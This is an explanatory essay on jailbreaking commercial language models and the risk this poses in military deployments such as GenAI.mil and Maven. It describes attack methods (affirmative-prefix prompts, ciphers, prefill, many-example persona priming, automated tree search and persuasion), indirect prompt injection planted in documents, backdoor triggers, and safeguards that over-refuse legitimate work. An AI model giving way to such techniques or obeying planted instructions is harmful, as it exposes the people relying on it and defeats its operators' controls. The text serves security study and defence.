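# Jailbreaks of deployed language models and their reliability in military use

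## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the military uses of language models

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots and other products on these models, with safeguards meant to stop them from helping with tasks such as making nerve agents or breaking into other people's computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output the safeguards are meant to prevent. The word comes from mobile phones, which owners "jailbreak" to get round the manufacturer's restrictions.

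MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, gives nearly the same definition in *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE says attackers use jailbreaks to get information the model holds, to produce harmful content such as malicious commands or tailored scam emails, or to use the tools an operator has connected to the model. Its definition is wider in that it also covers changing the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing, and then they don't need a specially written prompt. Jailbreaks that rely only on prompts matter most when the model runs on someone else's servers and the attacker can only send it text.

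Armed forces now run versions of the same commercial models on their own networks, both for paperwork and in software that helps officers decide what to strike.

### The path of a request

Suppose a public library offers its readers a chatbot, and the company behind the model forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels to anyone, just as real developers forbid their models to help anyone make nerve agents. A reader asks the chatbot who the murderer is in a novel she has not finished.

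The library's software first puts a block of text called the system prompt in front of the reader's question. The library writes this text as the operator (the organisation that deploys the model). It might tell the model to recommend books, use plain English and say nothing about endings. System prompts are attractive because the library can change them in a minute. However, the model takes in the system prompt and the question as one run of text, with only markers between them. Training makes the model likely to put the operator's words above the reader's, but nothing enforces that ranking, and a well-phrased message can override it. The library also cannot write instructions for questions it did not anticipate.

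The developer trained the model to refuse certain requests before the library rented it. Puscas, in *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing, and it absorbs whatever that writing contains, including endings. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on curated examples of instructions and good responses. People then rank a sample of its answers, a second model learns from those rankings to score new answers, and the scores guide further training of the original. To teach refusal, the developer includes requests for endings among the examples and rewards answers that politely decline. The model still has the endings afterwards but is unlikely to reveal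 them in response to the kinds of request that the training covered. An unfamiliar kind of request may still get one.

Many developers therefore add safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. An input classifier checks the reader's question. An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the main model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. Because the classifier is a separate model, an argument that gets around the main model's training may not affect it, so the attacker has to beat both at once. Classifiers can still miss harmful exchanges. A reader can split her question into innocent parts (who had a key to the study, who inherits) and put the pieces together herself, and an answer in the form of a riddle may pass a filter that looks for plain statements. To miss fewer harmful requests, developers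 usually have classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, which can include ordinary questions about chapter one. Declining or blocking a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and refusal training can cause it too.

Monitoring happens after the model has answered. The developer's software and staff search the logs for patterns, such as one account that asked about forty endings in an hour, then suspend the account and use the examples to improve the other layers. Monitoring can catch the reader who split her question across several messages, which a check on single messages cannot. But it comes too late to stop her from learning what the model has already told her, and she can open another account. It also covers only the traffic the developer can see, and the developer may see none of the traffic on a classified military network.

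These layers keep changing. According to MITRE, attackers revise a prompt until it works and then often publish it, and developers update their safeguards in response. A test result therefore applies to the model and its filters as they were at the time of the test.

### Terms and measurement

If a model is supposed to keep the endings of novels secret, a narrow jailbreak gets a user the ending of one novel, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets her the ending of any novel. Universal jailbreaks worry developers far more because someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

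Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction its operator did not authorise. In a direct prompt injection, the user gives the instruction, as when a reader gets the library's chatbot to talk like a pirate even though its system prompt requires plain English. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in material the model reads. For example, a publisher might hide a line in a page of book reviews that tells any AI system to recommend its new thriller. When the chatbot looks up reviews for a reader who doesn't know about the line, it recommends the thriller. A classifier that looks for book endings would not block this response, because the recommendation is harmless in itself and the problem is where the instruction came from. Prompt injection can overlap with jailbreaking, since planted text can also carry a jailbreak.

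The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = confirmed jailbreaks ÷ attempts

If testers make 200 attempts to get the library's chatbot to reveal how a mystery ends, and 30 of them produce the true ending, the success rate is 15%. That figure means little unless the testers also report which attack they used, on which target, and who or what judged the results. For example, a chatbot that names the wrong murderer has stopped refusing but has not revealed the ending, so a lenient judge will count the attempt as a success and a strict one will not.

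The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate of each one. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attackers can often do better with adaptive attacks, which rewrite the input in response to the target's answers. A low success rate per attempt is therefore reassuring only if something also limits the number of attempts.

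### Where armed forces use language models

Most of the public evidence is American. On 9 December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil, a website that offered its staff a special version of Google's Gemini. The department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). All three may handle sensitive but unclassified information. By the end of August the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and in late September a senior official said the site had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These are the department's own figures, and they do not measure how much anyone relies on the answers.

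Most of this work is office work. A person familiar with OpenAI's part in it told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it involved personnel matters, logistics and contracting. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes staff who use AI to draft reports to Congress. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that team members may not bring in a product they have not run through AI at least once.

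Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024 to bring Claude onto classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude was still the only model there. The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over contract terms, and by May the department had taken on eight other companies for classified work. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop (2026) that much of the benefit would again be in clerical work on briefing papers, rigid forms and talking points.

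The important exception is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends options for a human who decides. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. An officer can then pick a target, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

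The models that draw the boxes are not language models. CSIS describes the language model's role more cautiously, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents and on demonstrations, one of which showed features that were only planned. The language model appears to answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, help develop courses of action and work through documents that users upload. It also helps with the rules on which intelligence may go to allies. Every US combatant command uses Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgets, as Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported. Some NATO allies also use it.

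Maven became famous in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by a White House count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, on AI tools that sift data in seconds, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on how Maven takes its users from a target to a plan to a strike. On 17 March Stanley said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that Maven had run on Claude when he told reporters that it had moved to other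 models "months ago". Maven's role in choosing targets in Iran and its use of Claude can therefore count as confirmed.

Claude's own contribution to the target lists is less certain. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The News International, cited three unnamed people who said that Maven, with Claude inside it, was helping to prioritise targets in real time. In *Testing the Limits*, the scholars Shoker and Dorsey state without qualification that language models identified and prioritised targets in Iran. Scientific American described a more limited role, in which Claude summarises information and cannot pull a trigger. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a summary that makes one site seem more urgent than another already helps set priorities. But no public record shows how many entries on a target list a language model handled, or what officers did with its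 output. Even less is publicly known about Claude's part in the early 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. CSIS says only that press reports place Claude in an unspecified Palantir system.

Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on American television in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models. According to Michael, Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok instead of Claude. Changing suppliers does not remove the problem, because safeguards on any of these models can fail.

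### Who could attack, and what can go wrong

The people who might attack such a system differ mainly in what they can reach.

An authorised user can log in and type prompts to the model. GenAI.mil has some two million users of many kinds, and most of those who try to get round a refusal will probably be staff trying to meet a deadline. A spy with a valid login has the same access. Both face every layer of safeguards and can try as many times as the monitoring allows.

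An insider can access the model's training, system prompt or filters, and may not need a jailbreak because switching off a filter is simpler. On a podcast in March 2026, Michael said that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misled the military or ignored its instructions (Fortune, 2026). He was in a dispute with a developer at the time, but the technical concern does not depend on his motives. Puscas describes how hired annotators could corrupt a model by ranking its answers dishonestly. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military risk, Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite experiments in which models behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, and research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

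An outside attacker can plant text on a web page or in a file that the model will read later, without ever logging in. GenAI.mil reads both, and its users had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents by May 2026, according to CDO Magazine (2026). Decision-support systems are even more exposed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system that builds a ranked target list from satellite pictures, intercepted enemy messages and civilians' social media posts. The enemy may have written any of those messages and some of the posts. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox or let the official build agents (models connected to tools, so that their output causes actions). The lack of inbox access improves security, because email is one of the easiest ways for an attacker to get text to the model. The limit on agents evidently does not apply to everyone,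 as CDO Magazine reported more than 870,000 agent sessions.

An outsider with an ordinary subscription can practise jailbreaks for weeks on the public version of a model the military uses. A jailbreak that works there may also work on the military version, since the Pentagon's stated plan is to buy commercial models and customise them. It may also fail, because the two versions can differ. The military version can have its own system prompt and filters, and Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted safeguards on the versions in the military's unclassified systems. The attacker also cannot see the military model's replies and has to find a way to get the text to it, for instance by planting it in material the model will read. An attacker could also use the public model itself for help with an attack on a military network.

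The simplest failure is a model doing something it should refuse to do. For example, the library's chatbot gives away the ending, or a staff assistant tells a user something the department has barred. Deciding what a model should refuse is harder in an army than in a library, because a targeting officer has lawful reasons to ask questions that a consumer product would refuse to answer.

A model can also follow an outsider's instruction while its user does nothing wrong. The answer to an analyst's request may look ordinary, but a summary leaves out one report, or a site moves a few places down a list. A filter for forbidden content would not detect this, because the answer contains none. People must then find the error themselves, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that the pace of targeting in Iran threatened to overwhelm people's capacity to verify targets independently.

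A model can produce bad output without an attacker, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a mistaken strike resulted from altered input or outdated input. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that any role for AI is unclear and that the most likely cause is human error: intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base.

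The remaining failure is that safeguards, or repairs to them, stop legitimate work. A senior official complained to Axios that the Pentagon could not work with a system in which Claude might "unexpectedly block certain applications" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Repairs can block even more legitimate work if a developer responds to a new jailbreak by making filters much stricter or taking the model offline.

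The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which did not involve a jailbreak, gives some idea of the disruption that losing a model causes. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, an official told Air Force Times. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months, and any replacement for Claude on a classified system also needs security approval. New models can be slow to arrive on unclassified systems too. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and users got it at the end of August. Sankar says that the change did not hamper operations, and Michael says that it has "been great". Both have an interest in saying so, though they may well be right about Maven. But the government had given itself six months for the change, and users would have no such period if a developer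 withdrew a model overnight because of a jailbreak.

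## Why trained refusals can be bypassed

Refusal training doesn't work on every phrasing of a forbidden request, which is usually why developers have to tighten filters or withdraw a model. In *Jailbroken*, an early and influential explanation of this failure, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in how developers train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

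### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set the third objective against the first two. Suppose a reader tells the library's chatbot to begin its reply with a cheerful promise to help, and then asks who the murderer is. The promise itself is harmless, so the trained model is likely to produce it. A refusal is then unlikely, because promises of help are rarely followed by refusals in the text the model learned from, and the model will most likely name the murderer.

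Wei and colleagues checked this explanation by changing details of their attacks. When they replaced the promise with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack, which forbade the usual wording of a refusal, failed on every request when they reversed its rules. So the length or strangeness of the prompts could not alone explain why the attacks worked.

Mismatched generalisation occurs because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, including rare languages, codes and file formats. If the developer trained refusals only on questions in English, a question in Welsh might still get the murderer's name. There are also endless ways to phrase the same request, so no set of training examples can include them all.

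Attacks built on these two ideas worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They worked on all 32 requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming, even though the models had presumably been trained to refuse them. The judging was lenient, since any answer on the topic counted, even an inaccurate one. Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, and because a more capable model can read more kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

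Later tests support the coverage explanation, though developers have closed at least one gap. Earlier research had found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in languages with little training text. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated that test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 prompts and answers in ten languages. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in a group of languages that included English and Chinese, a difference that could be due to chance. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was within one percentage point.

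Improvements in models have also opened new gaps in safety training. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that recent models from the same three companies can learn an invented cipher during a conversation, and that their refusals weaken or disappear when the conversation switches to it. Earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker to retrain the model. Developers can add known codes to safety training, but they can't add every code that someone might invent.

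Attackers can also combine disguises, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. Testing twenty disguises one at a time leaves their 190 possible pairs untested. Protection is also uneven. In tests of resistance to jailbreaks, *aiXamine* (2026) found an average gap of 47 percentage points between a model's best and worst categories.

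The competing-objectives explanation is harder to test, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterwards as helpfulness outweighing safety. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and considers the reasons for failure insufficiently understood.

### The first few words of an answer

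Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model produces its answer one token at a time. Their account helps explain why the cheerful promise works.

Researchers tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 without safety training on 330 harmful instructions, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they forced its answers to begin with an apology and the words "I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1% without any further training. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

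To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after it. At each point in a harmful answer, they measured how far the two versions' predictions for the next token differed, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) ÷ q(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, where p is the probability the safety-trained model assigns to w and q is the probability the original model assigns to it. The sum is zero when the two models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

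Ordinary training is likely to produce refusals that can be bypassed, because it rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals do not begin with a harmful answer and then stop halfway. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a half-finished harmful answer that the trainers could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically, under assumptions about how the original model continues a text.

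The shallowness also makes refusals easy to remove. Qi and colleagues retrained a safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Newer models are also vulnerable. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested 23 ways of supplying the start of a model's answer on 50 open-weight models from six providers. All 50 produced harmful answers, and success rates often exceeded 95%. The attacker must control the start of the answer, which anyone running their own copy of a model can do but a user of a hosted chatbot usually can't. The attack is therefore a greater risk for open-weight models than for a service such as GenAI.mil.

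Developers can train refusals to go deeper into a reply. Qi and colleagues did this by training on example replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which improved resistance to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model decide whether to refuse in an assessment it writes before its reply.

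The word "shallow" can also mislead. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signals inside models that an answer was harmful. These signals grew clearer as the answer went on, but the models kept writing it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### A theorem about long prompts

Deeper training makes bad behaviour rarer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether making it rare is enough, and proved that under certain assumptions it isn't. They treat a model as a mixture of two components:

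P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to any piece of text before it receives a prompt. It combines a badly behaved component, P₋, which has weight α, with a well-behaved one, P₊. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good).

The theorem has three conditions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, where γ is a negative number no lower than −1.
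- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. In text drawn from P₋, the expected divergence between their predictions for the next sentence always exceeds a positive number β.

Then for any ε above zero, however small, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Bayes' rule explains why prompts can bypass trained refusals. We can treat the library's chatbot as a mixture of a discreet librarian and a gossip who gives away endings, with initial odds of one to a million that the gossip is answering. Each sentence of the prompt multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the sentence is in the gossip's kind of text than in the librarian's. If that factor is always 4, the odds after n sentences are 4ⁿ to 1,000,000. They are about one to a thousand after five sentences, about even after ten, and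 about a thousand to one in the gossip's favor after fifteen.

If training makes the gossip a thousand times rarer, the attacker therefore needs only five more sentences. The argument fails only if the weight is exactly zero, because multiplying zero by anything still gives zero. In this example, the theorem's formula gives 13 sentences to bring the average score within 0.1 of γ.

A protective system prompt doesn't change the conclusion, though the prompt length that guarantees a successful attack grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. An attack spread over a conversation can also need more text than one made in a single prompt, because each polite refusal is further evidence that the librarian is speaking.

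It is less clear how well real models fit the assumptions. Anyone can write a probability distribution as a mixture, so the theory depends on the other conditions, that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable. Nobody can extract such a component from a model to check whether it meets them, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 retrained to be disagreeable. The original model became disagreeable after reading roughly three sentences of the stand-in's text, about as their theory predicted. But being disagreeable requires no special knowledge, and no prompt can make a model give nerve agent instructions that it never learned and can't work out.

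*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested the Bayesian account more directly on three small open models. The researchers showed the models up to 128 examples of answers from personas such as a psychopath. With more examples, the models' behaviour changed slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off. A formula based on Bayes' rule predicted results it had not been fitted to with a correlation of 0.98.

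The constant factor of 4 is too simple, because each further example added less evidence than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a formula for the tipping point when evidence has diminishing returns. If the logarithm of the odds grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the gossip would need about 100 sentences to reach even odds, instead of ten. Such a prompt would still exist, but limiting prompt length would be a more useful defence.

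### The limits of filters

Wolf's theorem covers only the model, but many developers also put separate filters around the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues studied whether such filters could ever be complete. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings in order, so extra computers don't help.

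Ball and colleagues show how to hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, and the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking message. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model will find and obey these hidden requests, but no filter that runs much faster than that model can tell the messages from innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A stricter filter would not help, because to block these messages it would have to block innocent ones too.

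They prove a similar result for filters on outputs, even filters with more computing power than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to judge. The library's filter has an easier task, since it only has to check whether an answer names the murderer. The harm in an intelligence summary that leaves out one crucial report is harder to judge.

The proof's weak point is its model, which the researchers construct to look for hidden puzzles. The 2025 version acknowledges that this behaviour may be contrived. The 2026 version responds that an outside body's filter has to work for every model. That is a good argument against anyone who promises a universal guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the filters around Gemini or ChatGPT must fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result on this point.

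The assumption that filters are weaker than models is much more realistic, since a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) exploited this difference with disguised prompts that the main model could decode but the filter could not. According to Ball and colleagues, the attack worked on Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's chatbot.

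The researchers' own experiment is weaker evidence. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, and between 66% and 88% once the researchers had encoded them. But Llama Guard had more parameters than two of the three models it was guarding, so being smaller than the model can't explain all of its misses.

A defence that examines the model's internal workings falls outside the theorem. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found patterns inside small open models that distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. They made a version of Llama whose refusals had been removed skip the layers where those patterns were strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. That is encouraging for a model with no other protection, but a filter that disrupted 6% of ordinary requests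 would frustrate many GenAI.mil users.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

A jailbreak can be proven to exist and still be hard to find. Wolf's proof draws its sentences from the bad component, which an attacker cannot consult directly. Suppose that one candidate sentence in 50 has the required effect on the library's chatbot, and that the attacker needs ten that work. If the attacker picks ten at random, with no sign of progress, the chance that all ten work is about one in 10¹⁷. If the chatbot's replies reveal when a sentence has helped, the attacker can find them one by one in about 500 tries. The theorem does not distinguish between these situations, but in practice someone who has to plant text in a military system and never sees the answer is in the first, while someone who can chat with a model is in the second.

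*Mission Impossible* (2024) also proves that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but it assumes that the attacker can already push the model's output a certain distance towards harm. It also notes that if a prompt produces harmful output with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p calls on average. If p is one in ten million, that means ten million calls, which leaves plenty of time to catch the attacker through monitoring. None of these theorems takes monitoring into account.

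Short tests are a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied attacks that repeat a request with small random changes. Researchers often assume that failed attacks become rarer with more attempts according to a power law with a fixed exponent. In this study, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between a hundred and a thousand. Some of the change came from the limited number of requests in the test, so even the longer run does not give a reliable forecast.

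Defending a model is also harder than attacking it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, concludes that work on defences lags far behind work on attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one method that works. Copying a published jailbreak can also take far less effort than finding a new one.

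## An automated attack on three Claude models

Software can now do much of the work of finding new jailbreaks, which used to take a skilled person. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used one language model to attack three of Anthropic's Claude models, without a human expert helping to write the prompts. Franco heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which posted the study in June 2026. The study originally covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a model that Anthropic temporarily withdrew that month after a reported jailbreak. Franco added Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, some months later.

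The attacker was an open-weight Qwen model altered so that it no longer refused anything. An attacker that still refused some requests would have made the targets look safer than they were. The attacker worked through 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, misinformation and child safety. It could send text to the targets and read their replies, as any paying customer can. The tests left out the system prompts, output filters and monitoring used in finished products, so a well-protected product should resist these attacks better than the targets did.

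### Four kinds of attack

The attacks came from four families, all known from earlier research. One family, the fixed disguise, changes every request by the same rule, whatever the target replies. For example, a reader might ask the library's chatbot about the murderer in a simple code, or put her question inside a ready-made role-play script. Franco tried six such disguises on every request.

In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request using a technique people use to persuade each other, such as an appeal to authority, and sends it once. For example, the reader might write that she is the novel's editor and needs to check the last chapter. If the chatbot refuses, the attempt ends.

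Iterative refinement is an adaptive attack in which the attacker model rewrites the prompt to get around each refusal. If the chatbot replies that it doesn't discuss endings with readers, the attacker model might next pose as a librarian preparing a catalogue entry. Franco allowed up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams and stopped early after a success.

In tree search, the attacker model writes a few versions of the prompt, a scoring model rates the replies, and the attacker drops the weakest versions and writes variations on the best. Franco ran the search to three levels, with three variations on each surviving prompt and at most four survivors per level. A search that starts from a single request therefore uses at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts. Each search counts as one attempt, so the success rates for tree search are per search, not per prompt.

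### The five judges

Franco also used models to judge the replies because there were so many. During each attack, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five other models, from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen, then judged every flagged reply. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the reply as genuinely harmful.

The panel rejected slightly more than half of the 6,840 flagged replies. It made the most difference to iterative refinement against Opus 4.8, where the panel upheld only 15.5% of the flagged replies. If Franco had relied on the scoring model alone, the measured success rate there would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%.

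The judges disagreed a great deal, which makes the four-vote rule stricter than it sounds. Google's model found harm in 20% of the flagged replies, while each of the others found it in 58% to 67%, so a reply usually needed votes from all the other judges to reach four.

The panel could still miss jailbreaks or call harmless replies harmful. It saw only replies that the scoring model had flagged, so it could not recover jailbreaks that the scoring model had missed. No person has checked its verdicts at scale. However, Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's replies that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied what the attacker wanted. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". In another, it noted that the prompt looked incomplete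 and then set out all seven steps of a deception.

Franco counts both as jailbreaks. That seems right for the deception, but charities publish lists of the warning signs of emotional abuse, so some of the confirmed cases of this kind are probably less serious than the word "jailbreak" suggests.

### Results by model and method

The table gives the share of attempts that the panel confirmed as jailbreaks.

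| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The bottom row is the best basis for comparing the models, because all three were tested with both attacks on every request. The row for iterative refinement is a poor basis because that campaign covered 38 of the list's 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it partway. Franco gave up on running it against Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

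On the combined figures, the attack succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1. The success rate against Fable 5 was half that against Opus 4.8, and the rate against Fable 5.1 was three times that against Fable 5. Fable 5 has the lowest rate however many votes are required, but the order of the other two depends on the four-vote rule. If one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would have a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1. If all five judges had to agree, the rates would be 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

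Success rates also varied widely by subject. Across tree search and persuasion, 21.9% of attempts to get help with exploiting software flaws worked on Opus 4.8 and none worked on either Fable model, so someone worried about malware would have good reason to prefer either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, so it might not suit someone worried about propaganda.

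Fixed disguises almost never worked. Each request went through six of them, so the success rate per request could be up to six times the figure in the table, but even that is only about 1% for Opus 4.8. Franco takes this as strong evidence that disguise alone no longer works against leading models. However, the evidence covers only six well-known disguises, which developers have had years to train against. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The most successful attack, which conceals the request with an encoding, worked on 68% of requests. The invented ciphers described earlier are another reason to doubt Franco's conclusion.

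### Empty replies and persuasion

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from often returning no text. It returned text in only 56.1% of the combined tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply cannot count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that returned text.

For tree search, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost disappeared. The rates became 10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. The persuasion rates still differed, at 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50% respectively. Franco concludes that the models resist search about equally well once they engage with a request, but differ in how well they resist persuasion.

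The three recalculated rates are not directly comparable because each covers only the prompts that model answered. Fable 5 may have left the most obviously harmful prompts unanswered and replied to subtler ones, which would be harder to handle safely. An empty reply also keeps dangerous information from an attacker, so the original rates are the better guide to how secure a model is. The recalculated rates are more useful for warning developers who want to reduce over-refusal, because a model that answers more of these prompts may lose much of its apparent safety.

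Persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1. This rise is the most striking result in the study, but also the one most affected by a change in method. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer Qwen model than the one used on the other two models, so the rise could come from a weaker target, a better attacker or both.

Franco gives several reasons to think that the target matters more than the attacker. The two attackers are similar in size and closely related. A stronger attacker should not make any target look safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should also raise the success of every kind of attack by a similar amount, but most of the rise was in persuasion.

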